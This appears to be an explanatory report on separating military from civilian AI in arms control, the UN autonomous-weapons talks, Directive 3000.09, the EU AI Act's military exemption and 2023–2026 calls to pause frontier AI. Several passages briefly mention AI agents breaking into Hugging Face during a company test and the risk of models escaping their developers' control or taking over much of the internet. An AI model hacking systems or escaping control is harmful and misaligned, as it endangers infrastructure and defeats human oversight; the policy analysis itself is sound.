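If a rule bans an activity for every purpose, inspectors don't have to judge what the activity is for. The consultants proposed such a rule in 1946, which would have outlawed every national uranium mine, including those with peaceful aims. Governments could similarly ban all AI training runs above a certain size, so that inspectors would only have to find a large run, not determine its purpose. Proposals for treaties based on tracking chips use this approach. It makes cheating easier to recognise but no longer separates military from civilian AI, so a medical company would have to stop its large training runs too.

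### "The GPT Dilemma"

Hickey (2024), in *The GPT Dilemma*, applies Vaynman and Volpe's theory to general-purpose models at each stage of their development. Hickey, who worked at OpenAI, thinks integration will be high at every stage but that distinguishability varies a good deal.

- Inputs: Algorithms are the hardest to tell apart, followed by data. Hickey rates compute slightly better, because large data centres use conspicuous amounts of electricity and water. Those signs could show that someone is training a big model but not why.
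- Capabilities: Distinguishability falls as models become more general. A model that is good at long-term planning can help with a product launch or an invasion.
- Systems: The software around a model is moderately easy to classify, and weapons hardware is easy. A model may be able to predict a missile's path, but it can't stop the missile without an interceptor.
- Deployment: This depends on how specialised the military version is. A drone has room for only a small computer and can't wait for answers from a distant data centre, so its software differs from an office assistant's. Military planners have no such limits and could use the same model as a business.

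Specialised equipment can reassure a rival. In 2009 the United States planned to deploy its Aegis system in Europe to defend against Iran. Aegis could stop short- and medium-range missiles but would have been little use against Russia's long-range ones, and Vladimir Putin welcomed the plan. If general-purpose software could adapt Aegis to new kinds of missile, the same deployment would reassure Russia less, although the interceptors would still limit what the system could do.

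Hickey also suggests expressing how much civilian progress helps armed forces as a ratio, the percentage gain in military capability divided by the percentage gain in civilian capability. If models became 10% better at office work and armed forces became 2% more capable as a result, the ratio would be 0.2. If the ratio were near 1, a country that improved its civilian models would increase its military capability almost as fast, even if it didn't intend to. Hickey judged the ratio to be low in mid-2024 because models were too unreliable for most military work. It has probably risen since then, given that the Pentagon has used Claude to support real operations. Nobody has measured the ratio, and it is unclear what unit of military capability a measurement would use.

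Hickey recommends limits on weapons platforms rather than on models, because hardware is the easiest part to recognise. Another proposal is for governments to test one another's models, in a digital version of the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly unarmed planes over one another's territory. Such tests could build some trust, but a government could show inspectors one model and install another after they left.

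### Are military and civilian AI inseparable?

Dasdan (2025), in the preliminary working paper *The Tragedy of Productivity*, goes much further and calls civilian and military AI research "completely inseparable". Both use the same models, training methods and hardware, so Dasdan thinks it is structurally impossible to restrict one and permit the other. Dasdan considers nuclear technology partly separable because power stations and bombs need different levels of enrichment, while Vaynman and Volpe class it among the technologies whose civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. These views are compatible because the same plants can produce material for either use.

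Dasdan is largely right about the early stages of AI development. The transformer and the hacking ability of Claude Mythos both came from general-purpose civilian work, and attempts to remove such abilities have only partly worked. A government that wanted to prevent military benefits at this stage would have to slow the research itself.

Several counterexamples come from the later stages. Weapons in the field need durable, secure chips, and Hickey expects them to use older designs instead of the fastest ones. A restriction on missile processors would hardly affect a company training a chatbot. The Pentagon's planned data centres, however, would need the same kind of processors as commercial ones.

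Weapons integration is the clearest case in which governments can restrict military AI without restricting civilian AI. Before a model can operate a weapon, engineers have to connect it to sensors, a vehicle and a warhead, and then test the whole system. Few civilian products need any of that work. A government could forbid its armed forces to connect AI to nuclear launch controls without changing any commercial model.

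Armed forces also have data that companies lack, such as sonar recordings of foreign submarines. Training an existing model on this data can give it a military skill that it would not have gained from civilian development. In this case the military data is easy to identify but very hard to inspect, because a foreign inspector who saw the recordings would learn which submarines the country holding them could find.

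Anthropic's military and commercial versions of Claude had a shared origin but were deployed with different safeguards and permitted uses. Some research institutions keep military and civilian work apart by refusing military work. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) describes such commitments at several German universities and at CERN, the European physics laboratory, whose 1954 convention rules out work for military requirements. Since 2024 the European Commission and the German research ministry have pressed for closer links between civilian and military research. Refusing military work keeps an institution's staff and money out of weapons work, but it can't stop an army from using what the institution publishes.

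Dasdan describes civilian and military AI as identical technologies in different "deployment contexts", so rules could still govern deployment. Such rules could reduce the danger from AI in weapons and command systems without slowing civilian progress much. They would protect much less against a model that can hack power stations or escape its developers' control, because it would be dangerous before any army received it.

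### Rules that outsiders can check

A government that separates military AI from civilian AI may still have no way to prove it to other countries. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes an encouraging precedent from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Experts developed a detector that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off, with little disruption to the missile forces. Nobody has an equivalent for AI, and the paper argues that AI researchers should help invent one because diplomats can't do it alone.

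The paper suggests limiting compute for military AI only, if research confirms that more compute makes such systems more dangerous. This would spare civilian developers, but inspectors would first have to know which computers were doing military work. An army could avoid the limit by having a company train the model in an ordinary data centre and then copying the result. The paper accepts that governments are currently unwilling to open their military AI to inspection. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Better technical tools would make an agreement easier to check, but the 1946 consultants' strong understanding of their technology did not persuade Stalin to accept international control.

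Vaynman and Volpe suggest that, for technologies in the dead zone, governments should restrict behaviour instead of capabilities. For example, countries could promise not to attack one another's hospitals or electricity grids with AI. Victims would notice an attack without inspecting anyone's models, although they might struggle to prove who was responsible. But nobody can detect a violation until it has done harm. Governments might accept that risk for a cyberattack on a hospital, but not for an AI system that could start a nuclear war.

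## Rules that separate military from civilian AI: the UN weapons talks and the EU AI Act

Governments have tried two kinds of rule that treat military and civilian AI differently. Diplomats at the United Nations have spent more than a decade discussing limits that would apply to autonomous weapons but not to the underlying technology. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates civilian AI and exempts military uses. Neither effort focuses mainly on preventing catastrophe, and together they leave some of the worst dangers uncovered.

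### The 2015 open letter

In July 2015, AI and robotics researchers released a letter calling for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". By the following January, it had signatures from 3,037 researchers and more than 17,000 other people, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty.

The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) predicted that if any major power pressed ahead with AI weapons, a global arms race would be "virtually inevitable". It argued that armies could mass-produce such weapons cheaply because they need no rare materials. Some would then reach terrorists, dictators and warlords, who could use them to kill people of a particular ethnic group. Unlike later campaigners who wanted to stop frontier AI as a whole, the letter did not ask anyone to slow down research or mention AI escaping human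 control.

They also thought a ban would protect civilian AI. They wrote that most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons, just as most chemists have no interest in building chemical weapons. If other people built AI weapons, the public might turn against the whole field and lose its benefits.

That fear looks misplaced so far. Investment in civilian AI rose to hundreds of billions of dollars a year even though autonomous weapons were not banned and several armies fielded weapons with AI targeting. Civilian AI has had more trouble from governments that worry about its military value. The United States restricts exports of AI chips to China, and in June 2026 it put export controls on two Anthropic models because of fears about hacking. A ban on autonomous weapons probably wouldn't have prevented either restriction.

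Russia argued at the UN talks that a ban on killer robots could hold back civilian research because the same technologies serve both purposes, according to *Rusia nuk i përmbahet ndalimit të robotë vrasës*, an Albanian news report. This is a poor objection to a ban that covers only weapons, because civilian machines such as delivery drones don't need to select people to attack.

### The talks in Geneva

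The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates them to 2013, when the treaty's members agreed to hold informal expert meetings. A formal group of government experts later replaced these meetings. The members decide by consensus, so any of the 128 countries that have ratified the treaty can block an agreement.

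Between 2024 and 2026 the group met for 30 days to work out what an agreement might contain. Its December 2025 draft, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit its effects as the law of war requires. Other autonomous weapons would need "context-appropriate human judgement and control". To provide that, countries should limit what types of target a weapon can attack on its own, where, for how long and how many times. They should also be able to switch it off, and prevent it from significantly changing its own mission through learning.

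The limit on the number of attacks is the most directly relevant to catastrophic risk, because killing a million people with drones would take an enormous number of attacks. But the draft did not specify a number, and it said that countries "should" observe the limit, rather than "shall".

The group adopted a weaker final report by consensus in early September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), the group removed references to the design and development of weapons, and to ethics, predictability, reliability and explainability, after Russia, the United States and some others insisted on changes. Without the references to design and development, the report gives countries less guidance on how to build and test a weapon before a war, when they have time to correct its faults.

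Delegates explained their positions a week later at a preparatory meeting, which is transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, claimed that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians, and wanted each country to choose its own form of human control. Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, and warned that more talks without a mandate to negotiate would not settle anything.

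By then 76 countries supported negotiations, including 70 members of the convention, or about 55% of them. Austria, Brazil and five other countries put the proposal to the review conference in November, but it failed. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that members agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, and that activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that under the new mandate the experts will develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. This goes somewhat further than the previous review conference in 2021, which gave them ten more days of meetings to consider proposals.

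Countries that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention. In October, 163 states backed a resolution in a General Assembly committee calling for negotiations. Governments negotiated the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines and the 2008 ban on cluster bombs outside the convention after talks inside it disappointed them. The United States, Russia and China joined neither ban. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons might shame some armies into restraint, but it would not bind the countries best able to build millions of drones.

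Verification would be difficult even if those countries joined. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of the Altius drone, made by the American company Anduril. The drone can carry out a whole mission alone, but an operator has reportedly had to approve each attack. An inspector who took it apart could learn what it can do, but not how its owner would use it in a war.

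### Directive 3000.09

The United States has had its own policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve every shot, and American diplomats told the UN in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible.

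If the Army wants a drone that picks its own targets, three senior officials must approve it before formal development, and three must approve it again before soldiers receive it. Testers must show that it works in realistic conditions against an enemy trying to defeat it. If the drone can't finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must stop or request instructions. A later version with substantially different algorithms, targets or surroundings needs both approvals again.

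Some weapons are exempt from the senior review. They include supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships by shooting down incoming missiles, where a person may be too slow, and "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The second exemption can be hard to apply. For example, an operator might send a swarm of drones after a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether a person still selected the targets.

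The directive bans no type of weapon outright. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association told Breaking Defense that he thought the 2023 version was meant to give commanders and project managers "a green light", because it made clear how to get approval. The directive also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, such as a hacking agent, and any system that is not a weapon, such as a language model that advises a general. These are two of the military uses most likely to contribute to a catastrophe.

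The Pentagon does not always follow its softer guidance on AI either. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials on ten military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four of the projects said their requirements were not aligned with the department's 2021 principles for responsible AI. Officials on three did not know whether anyone would continue to monitor the system once it was in use. The office that teaches the principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. The survey covered ten of more than 300 projects, and some were at an early stage, but the unfilled posts affect every project.

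In May the Pentagon's Emil Michael told senators that the directive "absolutely needs updating", The Cipher Brief reported. He cited enemy capabilities, lessons from the war with Iran, and planned interceptors that would have to hit a missile within 90 seconds of launch. Memorandum 11 then gave the Pentagon until early September to rewrite the directive and, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), ordered annual reviews. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona asked Hegseth in a letter how the department would protect its troops and allies from mistakes in a rewrite on such a "compressed" timetable, DefenseScoop reported.

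The Pentagon's targeting doctrine suggests that policy is moving toward more autonomy. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a version approved in April describes a future in which AI starts actions while people monitor it. The doctrine also warns that future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. The two statements can both be true, since the doctrine is about the future and the official was talking about current practice.

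Congress may stop the Pentagon from rewriting parts of the directive. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Senate's draft defence authorisation would write the review process into law, create a record of failures and near misses, and forbid AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, though not from choosing nuclear targets. The draft would give much of the testing to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed cutting by two-thirds. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon.

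### How the EU AI Act leaves out the armed forces

The AI Act has the opposite gap. Article 2(3) exempts AI systems to the extent that a company or government supplies or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exemption applies whether a public body or a private contractor does the work, and whether or not anyone has modified the system first.

The word "exclusively" matters for dual-use products. Under Recital 24, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, the provider of a system sold for both military and civilian purposes must comply with the Act, but an army that buys the system can use it without following the Act's rules. If a military system is later used for civilian purposes, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use, and whoever uses it that way must make sure it complies.

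The EU AI Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". The risks lawmakers had in mind include help with biological and chemical weapons, offensive hacking and loss of control. A French company that trained a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and sold it to businesses would therefore have to test the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks it found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties would apply even if an army were also a customer.

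A defence contractor now trains the model further on drone footage, connects it to software that suggests targets, and sells the resulting system only to the army. The targeting system is exempt, so the Act does not require the contractor to assess its risks, keep logs or design it for human oversight. The contractor probably doesn't count as the provider of a new model either, because adapting a model to drone footage would take far less computing power than the threshold in the European Commission's 2025 guidelines. That threshold is normally a third of the computing power used to train the original model, or 10²⁵ operations in this example.

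| What happens to the model | Does the Act apply? |
|---|---|
| The developer sells it to businesses | Yes, with the extra duties for systemic risk |
| A recruitment firm uses it to rank job applicants | Yes, as a high-risk use |
| A contractor builds it into a targeting system for the army alone | Not to the targeting system, though the developer keeps its duties for the original model |
| The contractor also sells that system to the police | Yes, to the product and the police's use, but not the army's |
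| The army lends its version to earthquake rescuers | Yes, to the rescuers' use |

In this example, the Act covers the model's capabilities but not the weapon. The developer has to check for dangerous capabilities before the army gets a copy, which is very useful. But the contractor can remove the model's safeguards for its military customer, and the Act does not require anyone to test the system again.

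A developer could escape even the first set of duties by working only for governments, but few frontier companies would want to, because military contracts are worth far less than their civilian sales. A defence ministry that trained its own model would probably escape these duties, because Article 2(3) protects national governments' powers over national security. A lawyer might argue that the duties for models still apply, since the article mentions "AI systems" and not "models", which the Act treats separately, but the protection for national security doesn't depend on that distinction.

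The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, went further in its 2024 convention on AI. Article 3(4) excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention, echoing a clause in the organisation's 1949 founding statute. Article 3(2) lets countries choose not to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, on the understanding that they still respect international law and their own democratic institutions.

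### Reasons for the exclusion

One of the three main reasons Recital 24 gives for the EU's exclusion is that the EU's founding treaty makes national security the sole responsibility of each member country. This is a strong reason not to tell armies how to fight, but a weaker one for exempting the private companies that supply them. In 2020 the EU's highest court ruled, in a case about telecoms data, that a national security purpose does not by itself exempt a measure from EU law. Lawmakers could have tried to put some duties on contractors, although governments would have opposed them. The EU also sets conditions on the military AI it funds. Its defence fund may not support lethal autonomous weapons that can strike people without the possibility of meaningful human control.

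The second reason is that international law, including the law of war, suits lethal force better than rules written for consumer products do. An army can't ask enemies for consent before processing their data. The law of war already requires many countries to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. But its purpose is to limit suffering, particularly among civilians, and a lawful attack can still lead to catastrophe. An AI system might correctly identify a rival's missile base as a military target and recommend a proportionate strike that starts a nuclear war.

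The third justification for exempting military AI is secrecy, or what the recital calls the "operational needs" of national security. A public register of targeting systems would help an enemy. But the Act already partly addresses this problem by letting police and border agencies register some of their high-risk systems in a section that the public can't see. Armed forces could have inspectors with security clearances, so secrecy is a better reason to inspect military systems differently than to not inspect them at all.

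Digital-rights groups such as EDRi and Access Now objected to the exclusion, mainly because governments could invoke national security to avoid rules on surveillance. A broader criticism is that the law is strictest about software that ranks job applicants but has no requirements for software that helps decide whom to kill. This is a fair complaint about priorities, but deleting the exclusion would reduce catastrophic risk less than the complaint suggests. The Act's tests for high-risk systems cover threats to health, safety and individual rights, and no test in the Act measures whether a model would make a nuclear crisis worse.

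### Rules based on how AI fails

Some AI researchers think both kinds of rule use the wrong criterion. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) argue that lawmakers should regulate military systems by how they behave rather than by whether they are called autonomous. They would apply extra oversight to any system that depends on machine learning in a way that creates particular risks, such as failing in unfamiliar surroundings, and that helps to make or advise on decisions about lethal force.

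This definition includes planning software that never fires anything, but leaves out older weapons that follow simple, predictable rules, such as the Israeli Harpy, which has hunted enemy radars since around 1990. The UN draft covers the Harpy but not an AI adviser. The researchers' definition is better for catastrophic risk because an AI adviser is more likely than the Harpy to influence a nuclear crisis.

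They make five proposals. Two are bans, one on AI making nuclear launch decisions and the other on "AI generals" that give orders to human soldiers. A third is a standing international group that would set standards for testing military AI and revise them as technology changes, which is hard to do with a treaty. For instance, Directive 3000.09 leaves unclear how much an update must change a model before officials have to review it again. A targeting model trained in forests may fail in a desert, so testers should measure how much worse it performs in new places.

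The last two proposals deal with the unclear boundary between civilian and military AI. Universities and companies would declare how they keep civilian and military work apart. Governments would clarify when a civilian data centre becomes a lawful military target, which it can if it makes an effective contribution to an enemy's military action. If the French company in the earlier example ran its model for banks and the army on the same computers, an enemy might claim the right to bomb those computers.

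The testing proposal is practical but easy to evade. Governments would join voluntarily, and each would test its own systems with its own staff to keep them secret. That might catch honest mistakes, which are common enough to justify the effort, but it would not reassure a rival. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also concentrate on lethal force, so an AI agent built to break into power stations might not meet their second condition.

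### What the rules miss

Rules on autonomous weapons would address only a small part of the catastrophic risk, even if every major power accepted them. They could make drone massacres less likely, and in a crisis they might stop a machine from firing the first shot. But the UN convention covers conventional weapons, and a system that only gives warnings or advice does not fit its experts' definition of an autonomous weapon. Most of the ways AI could contribute to a nuclear war would therefore remain legal. SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that governments may be missing a chance to connect the weapons talks with wider discussions of military AI.

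The AI Act probably covers more of the risk than the UN talks do, because frontier models begin as commercial products and the Act applies to any that companies sell in Europe. So far, its exemption for much of the research and testing done before models go on the market has been a more damaging gap than its military exclusion. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a company's own test.

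None of these rules covers military hacking. The UN experts are concerned with weapons that engage targets in conventional war, Directive 3000.09 excludes cyber capabilities, and the AI Act exempts military use of them. If an army adapted a commercial model to attack power stations and then lost control of it, the developer's original tests would have been the only safeguard. The exemption would be much more dangerous without those tests, or if defence ministries began to train their own frontier models.

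## Calls to pause frontier AI, from the 2023 letter to the bills of 2026

Armed forces get most of their advanced models from companies, so a pause in training frontier models would slow both military and civilian AI. Unlike the EU AI Act or the UN weapons talks, a pause would not depend on distinguishing between the two. But if it applied only to companies, a defence ministry could keep training its own models. Most people who have called for a pause since 2023 have not said whether armed forces would have to stop too.

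### The open letter of 2023

The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked "all AI labs" to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It came out in March 2023, nearly eight years after the institute's letter on autonomous weapons. By early May it had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter called on labs to spend the six months writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not stop quickly.

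The letter describes a dangerous race only between laboratories, and does not mention armed forces, weapons or China. Nine days later, the institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that the call concerned "a very small pool of actors" able to train such models, which at the time meant companies. The institute listed "weaponization" among the harms AI was already causing, and pointed to its support for arms control at the UN. It therefore saw military AI as a separate problem with its own remedy.

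The institute responded to the worry about other countries by arguing that six months was too short for them to catch up, and that nobody wins by building an AI they can't control. The first argument works only for a short pause, and the institute admitted that the safety measures it wanted would take longer than six months.

Its precedent for a pause was the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists agreed on safety rules after pausing some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The example is less reassuring about armed forces, because the biologists' restraint had no effect on Biopreparat, the secret biological weapons organisation that the Soviet Union set up at about the same time, partly to use the new genetic methods.

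No leading laboratory paused, and Musk started a new AI company, xAI, the same year. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has since argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were still too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones.

### A treaty and a short statement

The campaign group PauseAI (2024) wants every member of the United Nations to sign a treaty under which an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would have to approve large training runs. Nobody could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. PauseAI counts a model as more powerful if it has over 10¹² parameters, takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train, or is likely to be more capable than GPT-4. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three times that parameter threshold, so China would have to stop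 companies like Moonshot from training such models.

PauseAI's proposal does not mention armed forces either, but the omission matters less in a treaty than in a letter to laboratories. A treaty binds governments, including their defence ministries, so it would cover military models unless negotiators exempted them. The proposal would still allow narrow systems. PauseAI's example is software that recognises cancer in medical images, but much of the software in autonomous weapons is also narrow and would stay legal.

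PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* suggests that economic sanctions may be enough to punish countries that break a pause treaty, but that "military intervention might be necessary in extreme cases". Enforcing a treaty meant to prevent catastrophe could then start a war, which is also the main danger of deterrence by sabotage.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a much shorter statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures. One signatory was Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who was once America's most senior military officer. The statement does not specify who should impose the ban or how to make China comply, which probably made it easier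 to sign. Taken literally, it would apply to the Pentagon and the Chinese army as much as to OpenAI.

Treaty proposals have usually been more explicit about military AI than the public appeals. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) would have each country prohibit the "civilian or military development" of dangerous AI systems. *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a forum post about another proposal, says that the proposal's rules would "ideally" cover models for civilian or military use. Including armed forces takes only a few words, so the public appeals probably left them out because of whom the campaigners were trying to persuade.

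### Amodei's plan to slow down

Anthropic revived the idea of a pause in June 2026. In *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026), scholars at Georgia Tech's Internet Governance Project replied that a moratorium could work only if every government and every computer company obeyed it. They doubted that the United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union would trust one another to stop, or let foreigners inspect their hardware and software. Each would also be tempted to cheat for military and business advantages. The scholars called those advantages "alleged", but their argument requires only that governments believe in them.

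On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown, a milder step than a pause. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and that the agents that broke into Hugging Face had shown what a badly behaved group of agents could do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

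His plan has three steps, and companies would keep training models throughout. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where competition law gets in the way. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

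The first two steps are for companies. In *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, Shultz (2026) quotes Amodei as wanting any slowdown "limited by the lead" that American companies have over China. If they slowed by more than that, Amodei argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

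Under Amodei's rule, a slowdown can never delay American AI by more than its lead over China. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead and drop to half speed, while Chinese companies carry on as before. The Americans lose half a month of their lead every month, so China catches up after 16 months. By then American AI is eight months behind where it would otherwise have been. If the Americans drop to a quarter of their speed, China catches up in about 11 months, but the delay is again eight months.

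Amodei hopes to gain "an extra year or two". Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the American lead is shorter than that. Open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese, matched the hacking ability of closed models only four to seven months older. Hacking is just one ability, though, and American companies may have better unreleased models. Chinese companies train partly on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, so an American slowdown might also slow them. Still, much of the time Amodei wants would probably have to come from Chinese restraint or from measures that hold China back. He proposes several such measures, including a ban on selling China AI chips and chipmaking equipment, a crackdown on unauthorised distillation and better security at AI companies.

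Shultz objects that Amodei gives no evidence that Chinese developers neglect alignment, and that the United States is the country now using AI for military dominance. The second objection is fair, since the Pentagon used Claude in the war with Iran, but it does not address Amodei's worry about what China could do with a stronger model later.

Amodei's essay is some of the clearest evidence for the rivalry route. In it, the head of a leading developer wrote that AI was advancing too fast to be safe, and that fear of a rival's military power should limit how much his industry slows down. Fear of China may not be the whole explanation, because Anthropic also had a commercial reason not to fall behind and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

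Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the plan, while President Trump rejected a slowdown. *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. This reaction was predictable, since Amodei wanted to keep chips from China while asking it to cooperate.

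Some analysts want to prepare for a slowdown without committing to one. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, responds to an open letter in which AI company employees asked governments to "pace" development. They recommend that the US government decide in advance what level of automated AI research is too dangerous, and encourage companies that reach it to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. They also want to extend the American lead in AI, which they think would give the United States more time and more influence in negotiations, and to fund better ways of checking what other countries are doing.

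By November, Amodei (2026) was calling a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, partly because he believed authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He now wanted a law with speed limits to keep AI from completely taking over its own development, along with risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators. Anthropic had long favoured risk assessments for "commercially released models", a phrase that would exclude a model built only for an army.

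### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas want to go much further. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, proposes that no "person or entity" may develop or deploy superintelligence. All advanced AI development would stop until a new cabinet-level agency had written rules and begun reviewing models. A company that broke the ban would face the "corporate death penalty", and an individual would face up to 20 years in prison. In a press release, Sanders's office presented the bill as a way to hold companies to their own promises, since Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all said they would stop or pause if their technology outran their safeguards.

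The bill defines superintelligence broadly, to include any system that matches human thinking "across a broad range of domains or tasks" or that someone could easily modify to do so. Today's leading models arguably qualify, so the ban on deployment could take existing products off the market.

Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported on 3 September that the sponsors had not released the full text. The summary does not mention the Pentagon, and its wording leaves open whether the ban would apply there. American courts usually presume that "person" in a law does not include the government. In 2019, for example, the Supreme Court held that the Postal Service was not a "person" who could use certain procedures for challenging patents. "Entity" is broader, and Congress could define it to include federal agencies. But the penalties seem designed for private developers,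 because a court can't dissolve the Department of Defense.

Sanders and Casar compare the prison terms they propose with existing ones for illegally developing nuclear weapons. American law forbids any person to develop an atomic weapon, except under a section that authorises the government's own weapons programme. A superintelligence ban on the same model would not cover the Pentagon and would give the state a monopoly on the technology.

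The bill would make it American policy to seek agreements with other countries and use export controls to prevent superintelligence anywhere. The American ban would not depend on China's agreement. Like other pending bills, it will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first.

Other bills would limit the Pentagon's use of AI directly, but their sponsors want to make military AI safer rather than reduce it. Besides its bans, the AI Guardrails Act declares that the Pentagon must "aggressively adopt" AI to stay ahead, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to provide for limitations on the use of artificial intelligence*. The lawmakers who want to stop frontier AI don't say what would happen to the Pentagon.

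### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which did not commit the companies to slowing down. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, each company promised four layers of protection: controls on its models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the process.

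Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reports that the Accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". He also described the approach as corporate "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). In early December the White House gave the companies until the end of the month to set up their safety teams and hire auditors.

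The Accord contains no promises by the government that signed it. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a promise that models will not hack into systems "in unintended ways". A model that hacked a foreign power station on a general's orders would be doing what its user intended. The summary of the Sanders-Casar bill has a similar gap, since the new agency would remove the ability to carry out "unauthorized" cyberattacks. Both texts address AI that escapes control, but neither clearly covers AI that does dangerous things on official orders.

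At the signing, Trump said of the contest with China, "Whoever wins super intelligence wins." He expected one side to win and probably saw no value in coming second. That belief makes a slowdown look like surrender, but it is compatible with safety checks that take little time.

If the Pentagon and China's army each secretly trained a general-purpose model stronger than any company's, the proposals would treat the two projects as follows.

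| Proposal | The Pentagon's project | China's project |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 letter | Legal, unless Washington imposed a moratorium that covered it | Not discussed |
| PauseAI's treaty | Banned, if the United States joined | Banned, if China joined |
| 2025 statement | Banned, if the model counted as superintelligence | The same, but with no means of enforcement |
| Amodei's plan | Outside the steps for companies | A reason not to slow down too much, and a subject for negotiation |
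| Sanders-Casar bill | Unclear | A target for agreements and export controls |
| White House Accord | Legal | Not discussed |

### Comparing safety spending with the military budget

One proposal does centre on military spending. In *A better statement on AI risk*, a forum user drafted a "Statement on AI Inconsistency" for experts to sign. Signatories would ask why the United States spends $800 billion a year on its armed forces but less than $0.1 billion on AI safety, a ratio of 8,000 to 1, if superintelligence threatens the country as much as all military threats combined. The post cites surveys in which the typical forecaster or AI expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity at 2% to 12%.

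According to the draft, anyone who thinks the ratio is justified must be 99.999% sure that no such catastrophe will happen. That number depends on an unstated assumption that the military threat to the United States is as bad as an 8% chance of catastrophe, since a risk 8,000 times smaller is 0.001%. If the military threat is smaller, the required certainty is even higher.

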